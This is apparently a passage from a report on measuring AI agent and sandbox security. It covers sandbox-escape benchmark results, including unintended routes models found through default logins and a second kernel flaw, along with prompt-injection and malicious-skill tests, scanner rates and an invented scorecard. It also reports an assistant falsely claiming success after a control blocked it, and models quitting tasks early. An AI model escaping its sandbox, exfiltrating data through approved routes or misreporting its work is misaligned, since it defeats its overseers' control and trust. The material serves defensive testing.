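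### Shortcuts, crashes and refusals

An escape can come from a weakness other than the one under test, and an attempt can fail for reasons other than the sandbox holding, so a score is meaningful only if testers rule out both.

During development, models found four routes that the researchers had not intended. In two, the model logged in to the machine outside the sandbox with default login details that the virtual machine software had left in place. The other two used a second flaw in the old kernel instead of the planted one. The researchers found all four routes by reading records of successful runs, then removed them. Such a run is invalid for the benchmark because it doesn't show the skill that the task is meant to measure. But it is the most valuable result a provider can get when testing its own system, because it reveals a hole that no one had listed.

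The paper's text reports no successes at levels 4 and 5 in the first round, but its full results list two level 5 successes for Opus 4.5. One shortcut may also explain this inconsistency, since both successes were on the kernel task where that model had found another way out.

Crashes produce the opposite error. In the longer runs, models sometimes broke the container or virtual machine while attempting an exploit and could do nothing more. This happened in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs, 20 of 31 for Opus 4.6 and 15 of 32 for GPT-5.5. The team counted these runs as failures, reasoning that a crash in a real system attracts attention and ends the attack. Mythos Preview's 84% could therefore understate how often it would succeed if it got a fresh sandbox after each crash, as a skill does every time somebody uses it.

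A provider should treat crashes as findings in their own right. In testing, most crashes affected only the container or its management software, but others took down the whole virtual machine, typically after a kernel exploit. If many customers' ordinary containers share one kernel, the same crash would stop all of their work.

Some models also stopped early. GPT-5.2 did so in 92.3% of its failed runs, often after declaring the task impossible, and scored well below the older GPT-5. Refusals were common in the GPT family and rare in the Claude models. A low score caused by early stopping or refusals doesn't show that the sandbox is secure, because invoice-reader's author can write a script that attacks it without relying on a model.

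### What a perfect score leaves open

SandboxEscapeBench shows that a capable model can find and exploit a known weakness in a container. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a summary of the first results, notes that every successful breakout relied on a publicly known flaw. AISI keeps a private set of tasks for its own evaluations. The public tasks contain deliberately planted weaknesses and exclude attacks on the hypervisor and leaks through the hardware. None of the tasks asks a model to break out of gVisor or a Firecracker microVM, so Mythos Preview's results do not directly show whether it could escape a patched version of either.

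The benchmark results are informative about unpatched sandboxes. Once a flaw becomes public, a sandbox without the fix starts to resemble those in the benchmark, so its security depends partly on how quickly the provider updates it. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) measured this delay for five products, along with other properties, on one server in May 2026.

| Product and boundary | Risky system features reachable, of 14 | Host details exposed, of 28 | Published flaws in two years (able or potentially able to cross to the host) | Boundary software in the default set-up |
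|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | 5 | 2 | 3 (0) | Current |
| E2B (Firecracker microVM) | 7 | 0 | 2 (2) | Unchanged for 399 days |
| microsandbox (libkrun microVM) | 11 | 0 | 0 | Current |
| Arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor microVM) | 12 | 1 | 2 (1) | Unchanged for at least 471 days |
| Daytona (ordinary container) | 11 | 10 | 4 (4) | Current |

The last column is worrying because people who installed E2B or Arrakis themselves did not get security fixes by default, even though the developers of Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor published them on the same day as the flaws. E2B's default had gone at least 44 days without the fix for a serious Firecracker flaw. E2B does not disclose which version it runs on its own servers, so its hosted customers can't tell whether they have the fix. An ordinary container, the weakest boundary in the table, was up to date.

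Microsandbox and Daytona each have 11 reachable features, but this does not make them equally dangerous, because microsandbox's belong largely to the virtual machine's own kernel and Daytona's belong to the host's. A flaw that can cross the boundary also does not always lead to a working attack. Neither of the two Firecracker flaws had led to a demonstrated full takeover of a host, though one let an attacker overwrite host files.

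The count of zero published flaws for libkrun does not show that the software is sound, because it has no public programme of fuzzing (feeding software malformed input to find faults) and Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no independent study of it. They treat it as unmeasured and leave it out of their ranking of published flaws. They also keep "inconclusive" separate from "pass" throughout, as any provider's test report should.

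Tests can also mislead by examining the wrong thing. An early version of the same study checked only the main thread of Arrakis's virtual machine software and concluded that it ran without a filter on system calls, but 32 of its 33 threads had one. Daytona's results for disk details changed from run to run, depending on what earlier sandboxes had left behind.

### Two accounts on one machine

Andronchik and Lokhmakov assume a single customer running untrusted code on its own servers. They exclude attacks by one tenant on another and leaks through shared hardware. SandboxEscapeBench tests whether code can escape from a container to its host, and SandboxEval tests a single customer's container. A provider that serves thousands of customers has to write its own tests for cross-tenant attacks and hardware leaks.

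The basic test uses two accounts. The tester leaves a marker in the first account's files, running programs and network traffic, then searches for it from the second. Both sandboxes should be on the same physical machine, because otherwise the test can pass without checking anything they share. The tester then repeats this with the second sandbox starting just after the first ends, which would reveal files that the clean-up missed. Next, the tester checks shared services, since the known leak between ChatGPT accounts went through one.

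### What zero escapes can prove

Suppose a provider has a model attack a patched sandbox 60 times and it never gets out. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that escape is impossible. If the true chance of escape in one attempt is p, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)^60. The highest p that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05

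p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

So the true rate could still be nearly 5%. For larger tests, dividing three by the number of attempts gives almost the same answer.

| Attempts without an escape | Highest plausible escape rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row applies to every result of 0 out of 5 in SandboxEscapeBench, for which Marchand and colleagues give an upper limit of 43%, using a slightly different formula. Even the second row allows for several escapes if a provider has a large catalogue. If 160 malicious skills, the lower estimate for a catalogue of 100,000, each made one attempt at a 4.9% success rate, about eight would escape.

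Runs that ended in a refusal or a crash did not test the boundary properly. If 15 of the 60 attempts ended that way, only 45 count and the limit rises to 6.4%.

The calculation also applies only to the attackers tested. At level 4 of SandboxEscapeBench, 12 models made a total of 117 attempts and never escaped. Treated as a single test, those results would put the escape rate below about 2.5%. Mythos Preview then escaped the same sandbox in three of ten attempts. It was a better attacker and had more tokens than most of the others.

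The formula also doesn't suit every attack. It assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is roughly right for a model that searches in a different way each time. A finished script usually works either every time or never. If invoice-reader's script contains an exploit for an unpatched flaw, 60 clean runs by a different attacker are not evidence that the exploit will fail. For the checks in the egress table, one careful attempt per configuration is more useful than many repeats, and a single success disproves the claim.

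### What outside researchers add

A provider's own testers tend to share its assumptions about where the boundary is. The Cloud Hypervisor flaw in the table above was in the disk-handling code. The project had already written a fuzzing test for that code, but its automatic checks compiled the test without ever running it. A security researcher from another project, Qubes OS, found the flaw by hand.

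Contests bring in more outside researchers. Pwn2Own, which pays researchers to demonstrate flaws, added a category for coding agents in Berlin in 2026. According to Rashidi, its rules excluded tricks that only change what a model writes, so an entry had to cross a security boundary during ordinary use. A single bug was enough to defeat OpenAI's Codex, and two entries succeeded against Cursor. Several attempts against Codex and Claude Code relied on flaws that the vendors already knew about, which suggests that outsiders can find a flaw before the vendor fixes it. These products run on developers' machines, so the results are weak evidence about hosted sandboxes.

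Outsiders cannot easily compare providers, however. Rashidi found that researchers almost never test isolation designs against one another on a shared benchmark. People who attack a hosted service from a customer account also can't see which machine they are on or read the host's logs. A provider that commissions a test can make up for this by giving the testers a command line inside the sandbox, two accounts on one machine and a description of the configuration. Extra information can make attacks much more likely to succeed. When Marchand and colleagues told Opus 4.5 which weakness a container had, its success on hard tasks roughly doubled, though the same hint barely helped GPT-5.

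The contract should also let the testers publish. AWS closed its name-lookup route only after BeyondTrust had done so.

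## Measuring the security of the whole assistant

An escape test covers only one part of an assistant. Testers could attack the sandbox around invoice-reader for a month and never reach the host, another customer or the internet. The forwarding instruction and the false bank account number could still work, because both use only access that the provider granted. In the Claude Cowork leak, files left through an approved address, and Anthropic wrote, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated."

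The provider therefore also needs tests that run the model, the skill, the connectors and the sandbox together, with the settings customers get. These tests have to include ordinary work, because an assistant could resist every attack by refusing every request.

### Five figures from the same test

Attack success rate = attacks that reached the attacker's goal ÷ attacks attempted

Task completion rate = ordinary tasks completed correctly ÷ ordinary tasks attempted

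False refusal rate = legitimate requests refused or blocked ÷ legitimate requests made

Added delay = (time with the defences − time without them) ÷ time without them

Added cost = (cost with the defences − cost without them) ÷ cost without them

Completion and false refusals need separate counts because a task can fail without being refused. *RuntimeTickets* (2026), a study of defences for skills, separates the share of harmless runs that a defence blocks from the share that deliver the requested output.

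A defence can score well on one of these figures and badly on another. In a small test with 30 attacks and 10 ordinary tasks, *OBLIVION* (2026) found that the defences Task Shield and ClawGuard stopped every attack, but Task Shield failed three of the ordinary tasks and ClawGuard failed one. The paper's own defence completed all ten but let a fifth of the attacks through. Loosening a strict defence can also remove most of its protection. When *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) added an allowlist to a permission system, the assistant completed far more work, but attacks succeeded almost as often as with no defence.

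Delay varies even more. According to *AttriGuard* (2026), an undefended assistant took 11 to 14 seconds per task on AgentDojo, a standard test described below. The paper's defence took 32 to 41 seconds. CaMeL, which separates planning from untrusted text, took ten to a hundred times as long as the undefended assistant, or about twenty minutes at the upper end. A bookkeeper might accept a wait of half a minute for an invoice, but not one of twenty minutes.

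### Attacks that never got going

An attack success rate can be low because the assistant resisted, or because the attack never reached it. In *AgentTrap*, Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (2026) separated these cases. They gave assistants ordinary requests along with installed skills, 91 of them malicious and 50 harmless, and used fake credentials and simulated servers to record any harm. They tested all eight models with a minimal set of tools, and six of them also inside a full product such as Claude Code.

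The last column below divides the successes by the runs in which the attack either succeeded or met an explicit refusal or block.

| Model and set-up | Succeeded | Blocked | Not triggered or unclear | Success among clear outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, minimal tools | 17 | 30 | 44 | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 2 | 37% |
| Claude Haiku, minimal tools | 27 | 1 | 63 | 96% |
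| Claude Haiku in Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 16 | 96% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, minimal tools | 43 | 0 | 48 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini in Codex | 64 | 2 | 25 | 97% |

The last column suggests that Claude Code hardly changed Sonnet's resistance, and that Sonnet looks almost twice as vulnerable in the first column because more attacks reached the point where the model had to respond. Only Sonnet with minimal tools was overcautious on harmless tasks, in 5 of 50. A provider should publish the unclear runs alongside the successful attacks, since leaving them out or counting them as defences makes different systems look more secure than they are.

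The test setup can also hide attacks. Yang et al. (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, confirmed the execution of a planted command in only one of 5,629 runs. They attribute this to a two-minute time limit and a restrictive sandbox, which typically cut the assistant off after it announced it would run the command.

### Turning the sandbox on and off

To find out what isolation contributes, a tester runs the same model with the same skills and the same attacks twice, once with the sandbox and once without. The results need splitting by harm:

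- **Host:** the attack changes the machine, installs something or takes stored passwords.
- **Data:** documents that the user supplied leave the system.
- **Connected accounts:** the assistant sends, changes or reveals something in a service such as the mailbox.
- **Answer quality:** the user receives a false or slanted answer.

As earlier sections explain, a sandbox should nearly eliminate the first harm, reduce the second, reduce the third only where a script would have stolen logins, and have no effect on the fourth. A single average over all attacks would not show these differences.

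No published study appears to have made the full comparison with third-party skills, though several have made part of it. *SkillGuard* tested three assistants with and without a permission system. Attacks disguised as ordinary skill guidance succeeded 53 times (35.3%) without it and 31 times (20.7%) with it. The test did not measure the effect of a sandbox, and some attacks on Claude Code failed only because it could not finish the task.

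*AgentWorm* (2026) tested an attack that spreads between OpenClaw assistants by writing itself into a file they read at startup. A malicious skill completed the whole attack chain in 82% of trials. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), no chain succeeded with OpenClaw's own sandbox on, whereas the most specific written warning to the model only cut success from 65% to 37%. Sandboxes are best at stopping attacks like this one, which depend on changing a file on the host, so the result does not show whether they would stop a skill that forwards an email or gives a false account number.

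*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) is the closest comparison, although it tested hostile text in project files and tool results, not skills. Its largest experiment ran 18 attack tasks and 12 ordinary ones, twice each, in five set-ups, all with the same open-weight model. The researchers judged the outcome from the changed files and from what arrived at their test servers, not from the assistant's account.

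| Set-up | Secrets disclosed (of 36) | Protected files changed (of 36) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added controls | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Check on each proposed action | 4 | 2 | 24 |
| Strict sandbox | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Both, with approved requests sent from outside the sandbox | 4 | 0 | 24 |
| The same, with a search for known secrets in each request | 2 | 0 | 24 |

The strict sandbox stopped every attack but also broke all twelve ordinary runs that needed the network. In the fourth set-up, a program outside the sandbox delivered approved requests, which made those tasks work again but also let four of the disclosures through. The program checked where each request was going but not what it contained. Protected files stayed safe in every set-up with the strict sandbox, so the only harm that returned was the disclosure of data.

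All five set-ups ran inside an outer container, so the experiment tests strict file and network rules, not the container boundary. Zero successes in 36 independent runs would leave a true success rate of up to 8% plausible. The upper limit is higher here because the runs are repeats of 18 tasks.

In a follow-up, the researchers replaced the search for secrets with a list of permitted messages. The list blocked both attacks, but it also blocked both legitimate uploads because they contained a line break written in an unexpected way. When the researchers allowed that variation, the uploads went through and the attacks still failed. A tester who counted only attacks would have missed this formatting problem.

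### What a full comparison would need

The test assistant needs a mailbox full of invented messages, fake passwords on the host, marked documents, and invoices whose correct amounts the testers know. Each of the four harms then leaves evidence that a program can check. Some of the attacks already exist. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) provides 155 cases, each with its own rule for deciding whether the unsafe action occurred, and *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) classifies risky public skills by harm and separates reading private data from sending it out. The testers would have to add attacks on connectors and attacks that make the assistant's answers false.

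A test of a sandbox needs a working comparison run without the sandbox. An earlier version of *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), a study of attacks through an assistant's memory, wrongly concluded that a sandbox made attacks more successful. The undefended version was faulty, and only 1 of 184 attacks had succeeded against it. After the repair, all of them succeeded, and the sandbox lowered the success rate in every comparison.

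A test of the sandbox's effect also has to keep the program around the model the same. *SkillHarm* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 resisted one type of skill attack much better in Claude Code than in OpenCode, another coding assistant. Comparing a laptop product with a different hosted product would therefore mix the effect of the sandbox with the effects of the products' other differences.

A separate pair of runs should test connector permissions, because a tester who narrows them while adding the sandbox can't tell which change helped. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) has a test design worth copying for tenant isolation. It kept the model, prompt and tools identical and changed only what the agent could reach without using the tools. In one arm, none of the twelve leaks passed through the tools, so checking only tool calls would have missed them all.

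### What the available tests cover

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, places hostile text in the results that an agent's tools return. It then checks the final state of the simulated services, so the same runs measure both how often attacks succeed and how much work the agent completes. Singh and Srinivasa cite AgentDojo results for two defenses. Progent, which checks each tool call against written rules, cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o. Completion of ordinary tasks fell from 79.4% to 76.3%, while completion under attack rose from 54.0% to 61.3%. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

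AgentDojo's hostile text arrives as data and not as a skill's instructions, so a good score is only weak evidence about malicious skills.

**MalSkillBench** contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular harmless ones, but it tests the scanners that inspect skills, not the assistants that use them. The researchers generated most of the malicious skills to cover 108 combinations of attack type, behaviour and hiding place, and kept only those whose harmful behaviour they could confirm in a monitored run. The other main group of malicious skills is 703 real ones from ClawHub.

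| Scanner | Caught, whole benchmark | Caught, real skills only | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 0.1% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% | 2.1% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 36.6% |

VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus engines, recognises the ordinary malware that about 87% of the real malicious skills deliver, but it caught only 9% of the real skills that steal credentials. A provider that tested scanners only on past attacks would therefore choose one that works well against last winter's campaign but poorly against invoice-reader. The best overall scanner, Sentry's, caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 23% of the harmless ones. AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's scanner each caught only about a third of the skills whose instructions slant the assistant's answers.

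*SkillSecurer* (2026) points out that the benchmark's public release omits the files that record the correct label and the evidence for each sample, so outsiders can't fully check the scores.

Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark measures how often prompt injection succeeds against a model, including when the attacker can try repeatedly. It does not test the sandbox or the customer's permissions.

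None of the three covers all four harms, and research on the defences has the same gaps. Rashidi's survey includes five papers on isolation and six on access control, but none tests its approach against the other group's on a shared benchmark. A provider therefore can't look up whether stronger isolation or narrower permissions would stop more of the same attacks. Research on timing flaws is also separate. A timing flaw occurs when something changes after a program checks it but before the program acts on the result, much as when a skill's author edits the files after a review. Rashidi found that papers on these flaws and papers on tampered MCP tools don't cite one another, although both describe relying on an outdated check.

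### One attempt and a hundred

A fixed attacker works through a list of attacks written in advance, while an adaptive attacker sees what failed and changes the next attempt, as SkillJect's automated loop did. Fixed lists are easy to run and repeat, but a developer can train a model until it resists everything on the list.

Anthropic reports both kinds of pressure for Claude Opus 4.7 on Gray Swan's benchmark. About 0.1% of single attempts succeeded, and the figure rose to between 5% and 6% after 100 adaptive attempts. Repetition alone could explain that rise. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be higher than the measured figure:

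1 − (1 − 0.001)^100 ≈ 9.5%

Either the single-attempt rate is a little under 0.1%, or every attempt fails in some of the test scenarios. The single-attempt rate describes an attacker who gives up after one failure, which a skill's author has no reason to do.

Tests of Anthropic models newer than Opus 4.7 have used different attacks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) searched for jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get harmful output, rather than prompt injection. On a matched set of attacks, 2.7% succeeded against Fable 5, 5.8% against Opus 4.8 and 8.2% against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, so a model update doesn't necessarily improve security.

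Automated attackers are improving as well. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, and it had some success against every model it trained on. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results from running Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, on 85 recorded agent sessions. It warns against using them to compare models, partly because Shade trained against Claude models. An attacker trained on one company's models may make another company's look safer than they are.

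### Ten successes in ten thousand sessions

Suppose 10,000 sessions contain hostile text and the attack success rate is 0.1%:

10,000 × 0.001 = 10 expected successes

The harm depends on what those ten misled assistants can reach. If each can forward a month of supplier mail, say 40 messages, the attacker receives about 400 emails. If each can only read one folder of invoices and cannot send anything, the attacker receives none, although ten bookkeepers may still get a wrong answer. Narrowing the permissions reduces the harm more here than halving the attack rate, which would still leave about 200 stolen emails.

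The estimate of ten assumes a fresh, untested attack in every session. But invoice-reader's author can test different wordings on an ordinary account and publish one that works. Every user then receives the same text. If it succeeds half the time, 10,000 sessions would give about 5,000 successes. The benchmark rate is a reasonable estimate for scattered hostile web pages, but it could be far too low for a popular malicious skill.

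### A scorecard for invoice-reader

All the numbers in this table are invented. In this hypothetical example, a provider tests several malicious versions of invoice-reader with the same model and the same program around it, using 100 attacks for each harm and 200 ordinary bookkeeping tasks. The assistant can send mail freely in the first two set-ups. In the third, it can read one folder of invoices and send nothing.

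| Measure (invented numbers) | Laptop, no sandbox | Sandbox | Sandbox, narrow mail permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host attacks that succeeded | 62 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Data attacks that succeeded | 58 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Account attacks that succeeded | 47 of 100 | 23 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Answer attacks that succeeded | 70 of 100 | 71 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 186 of 200 | 179 of 200 | 168 of 200 |
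| False refusals | 2 of 200 | 9 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Typical time per task | 21 seconds | 23 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Cost per task | $0.05 | $0.08 | $0.08 |

Over all 400 attacks, the success rate falls from 59% on the laptop to 27% in the sandbox and 18% with the narrow permission. These averages depend on how many attacks of each type the provider chose to run. Without the answer attacks, the success rate with the narrow permission would be 0.3%.

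The sandbox stops the host attacks but changes the number of false answers by no more than one run. Some data still leaves the sandboxed assistant because the model can attach an invoice to an email. The narrow permission closes that route but causes 11 more false refusals, probably of requests to send a reply to a supplier. A provider could avoid most of these refusals by letting the assistant write drafts for the bookkeeper to send. The 70 false answers need a different control, such as comparing account numbers with the firm's supplier records.

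The zeros are not proof either. No successes in 100 attempts still leaves a rate of up to 3% plausible.

### Questions for a provider

A buyer rarely has the means to run these tests, but can ask for the results and for enough detail to judge them.

1. **Which product, model and settings did you test?** The figures should describe the default settings that the buyer will receive, and the provider should say whether it repeats the tests when the model changes.
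2. **Did the attacks include malicious skills?** Results for hostile web pages or emails do not answer this question.
3. **What share of attacks succeeded for each type of harm?** Ask for the number of runs as well, and for how the provider counted crashes, refusals and attacks that never started.
4. **How many attempts did the attacker get, and could it learn from failures?** A single-attempt rate without a repeated one is half an answer.
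5. **How many ordinary tasks did the assistant complete, and how many did it wrongly refuse, with the same defences on?** Delay and cost belong here too.
6. **Did the same attacks work with the sandbox off?** If the provider never checked, a low rate may only mean that the attacks were weak.
7. **How did you decide that an attack had failed?** Changed files, sent messages and network records are good evidence. The assistant's own report is not. In Singh and Srinivasa's follow-up, the assistant claimed to have published its report after all four attempts that the control had blocked.
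8. **If a skill fully misleads the model, what can it still read, send or change in our accounts?** The provider should be able to answer this from the permissions alone, without quoting a success rate.
9. **May our own testers repeat the work with two accounts and publish what they find?**
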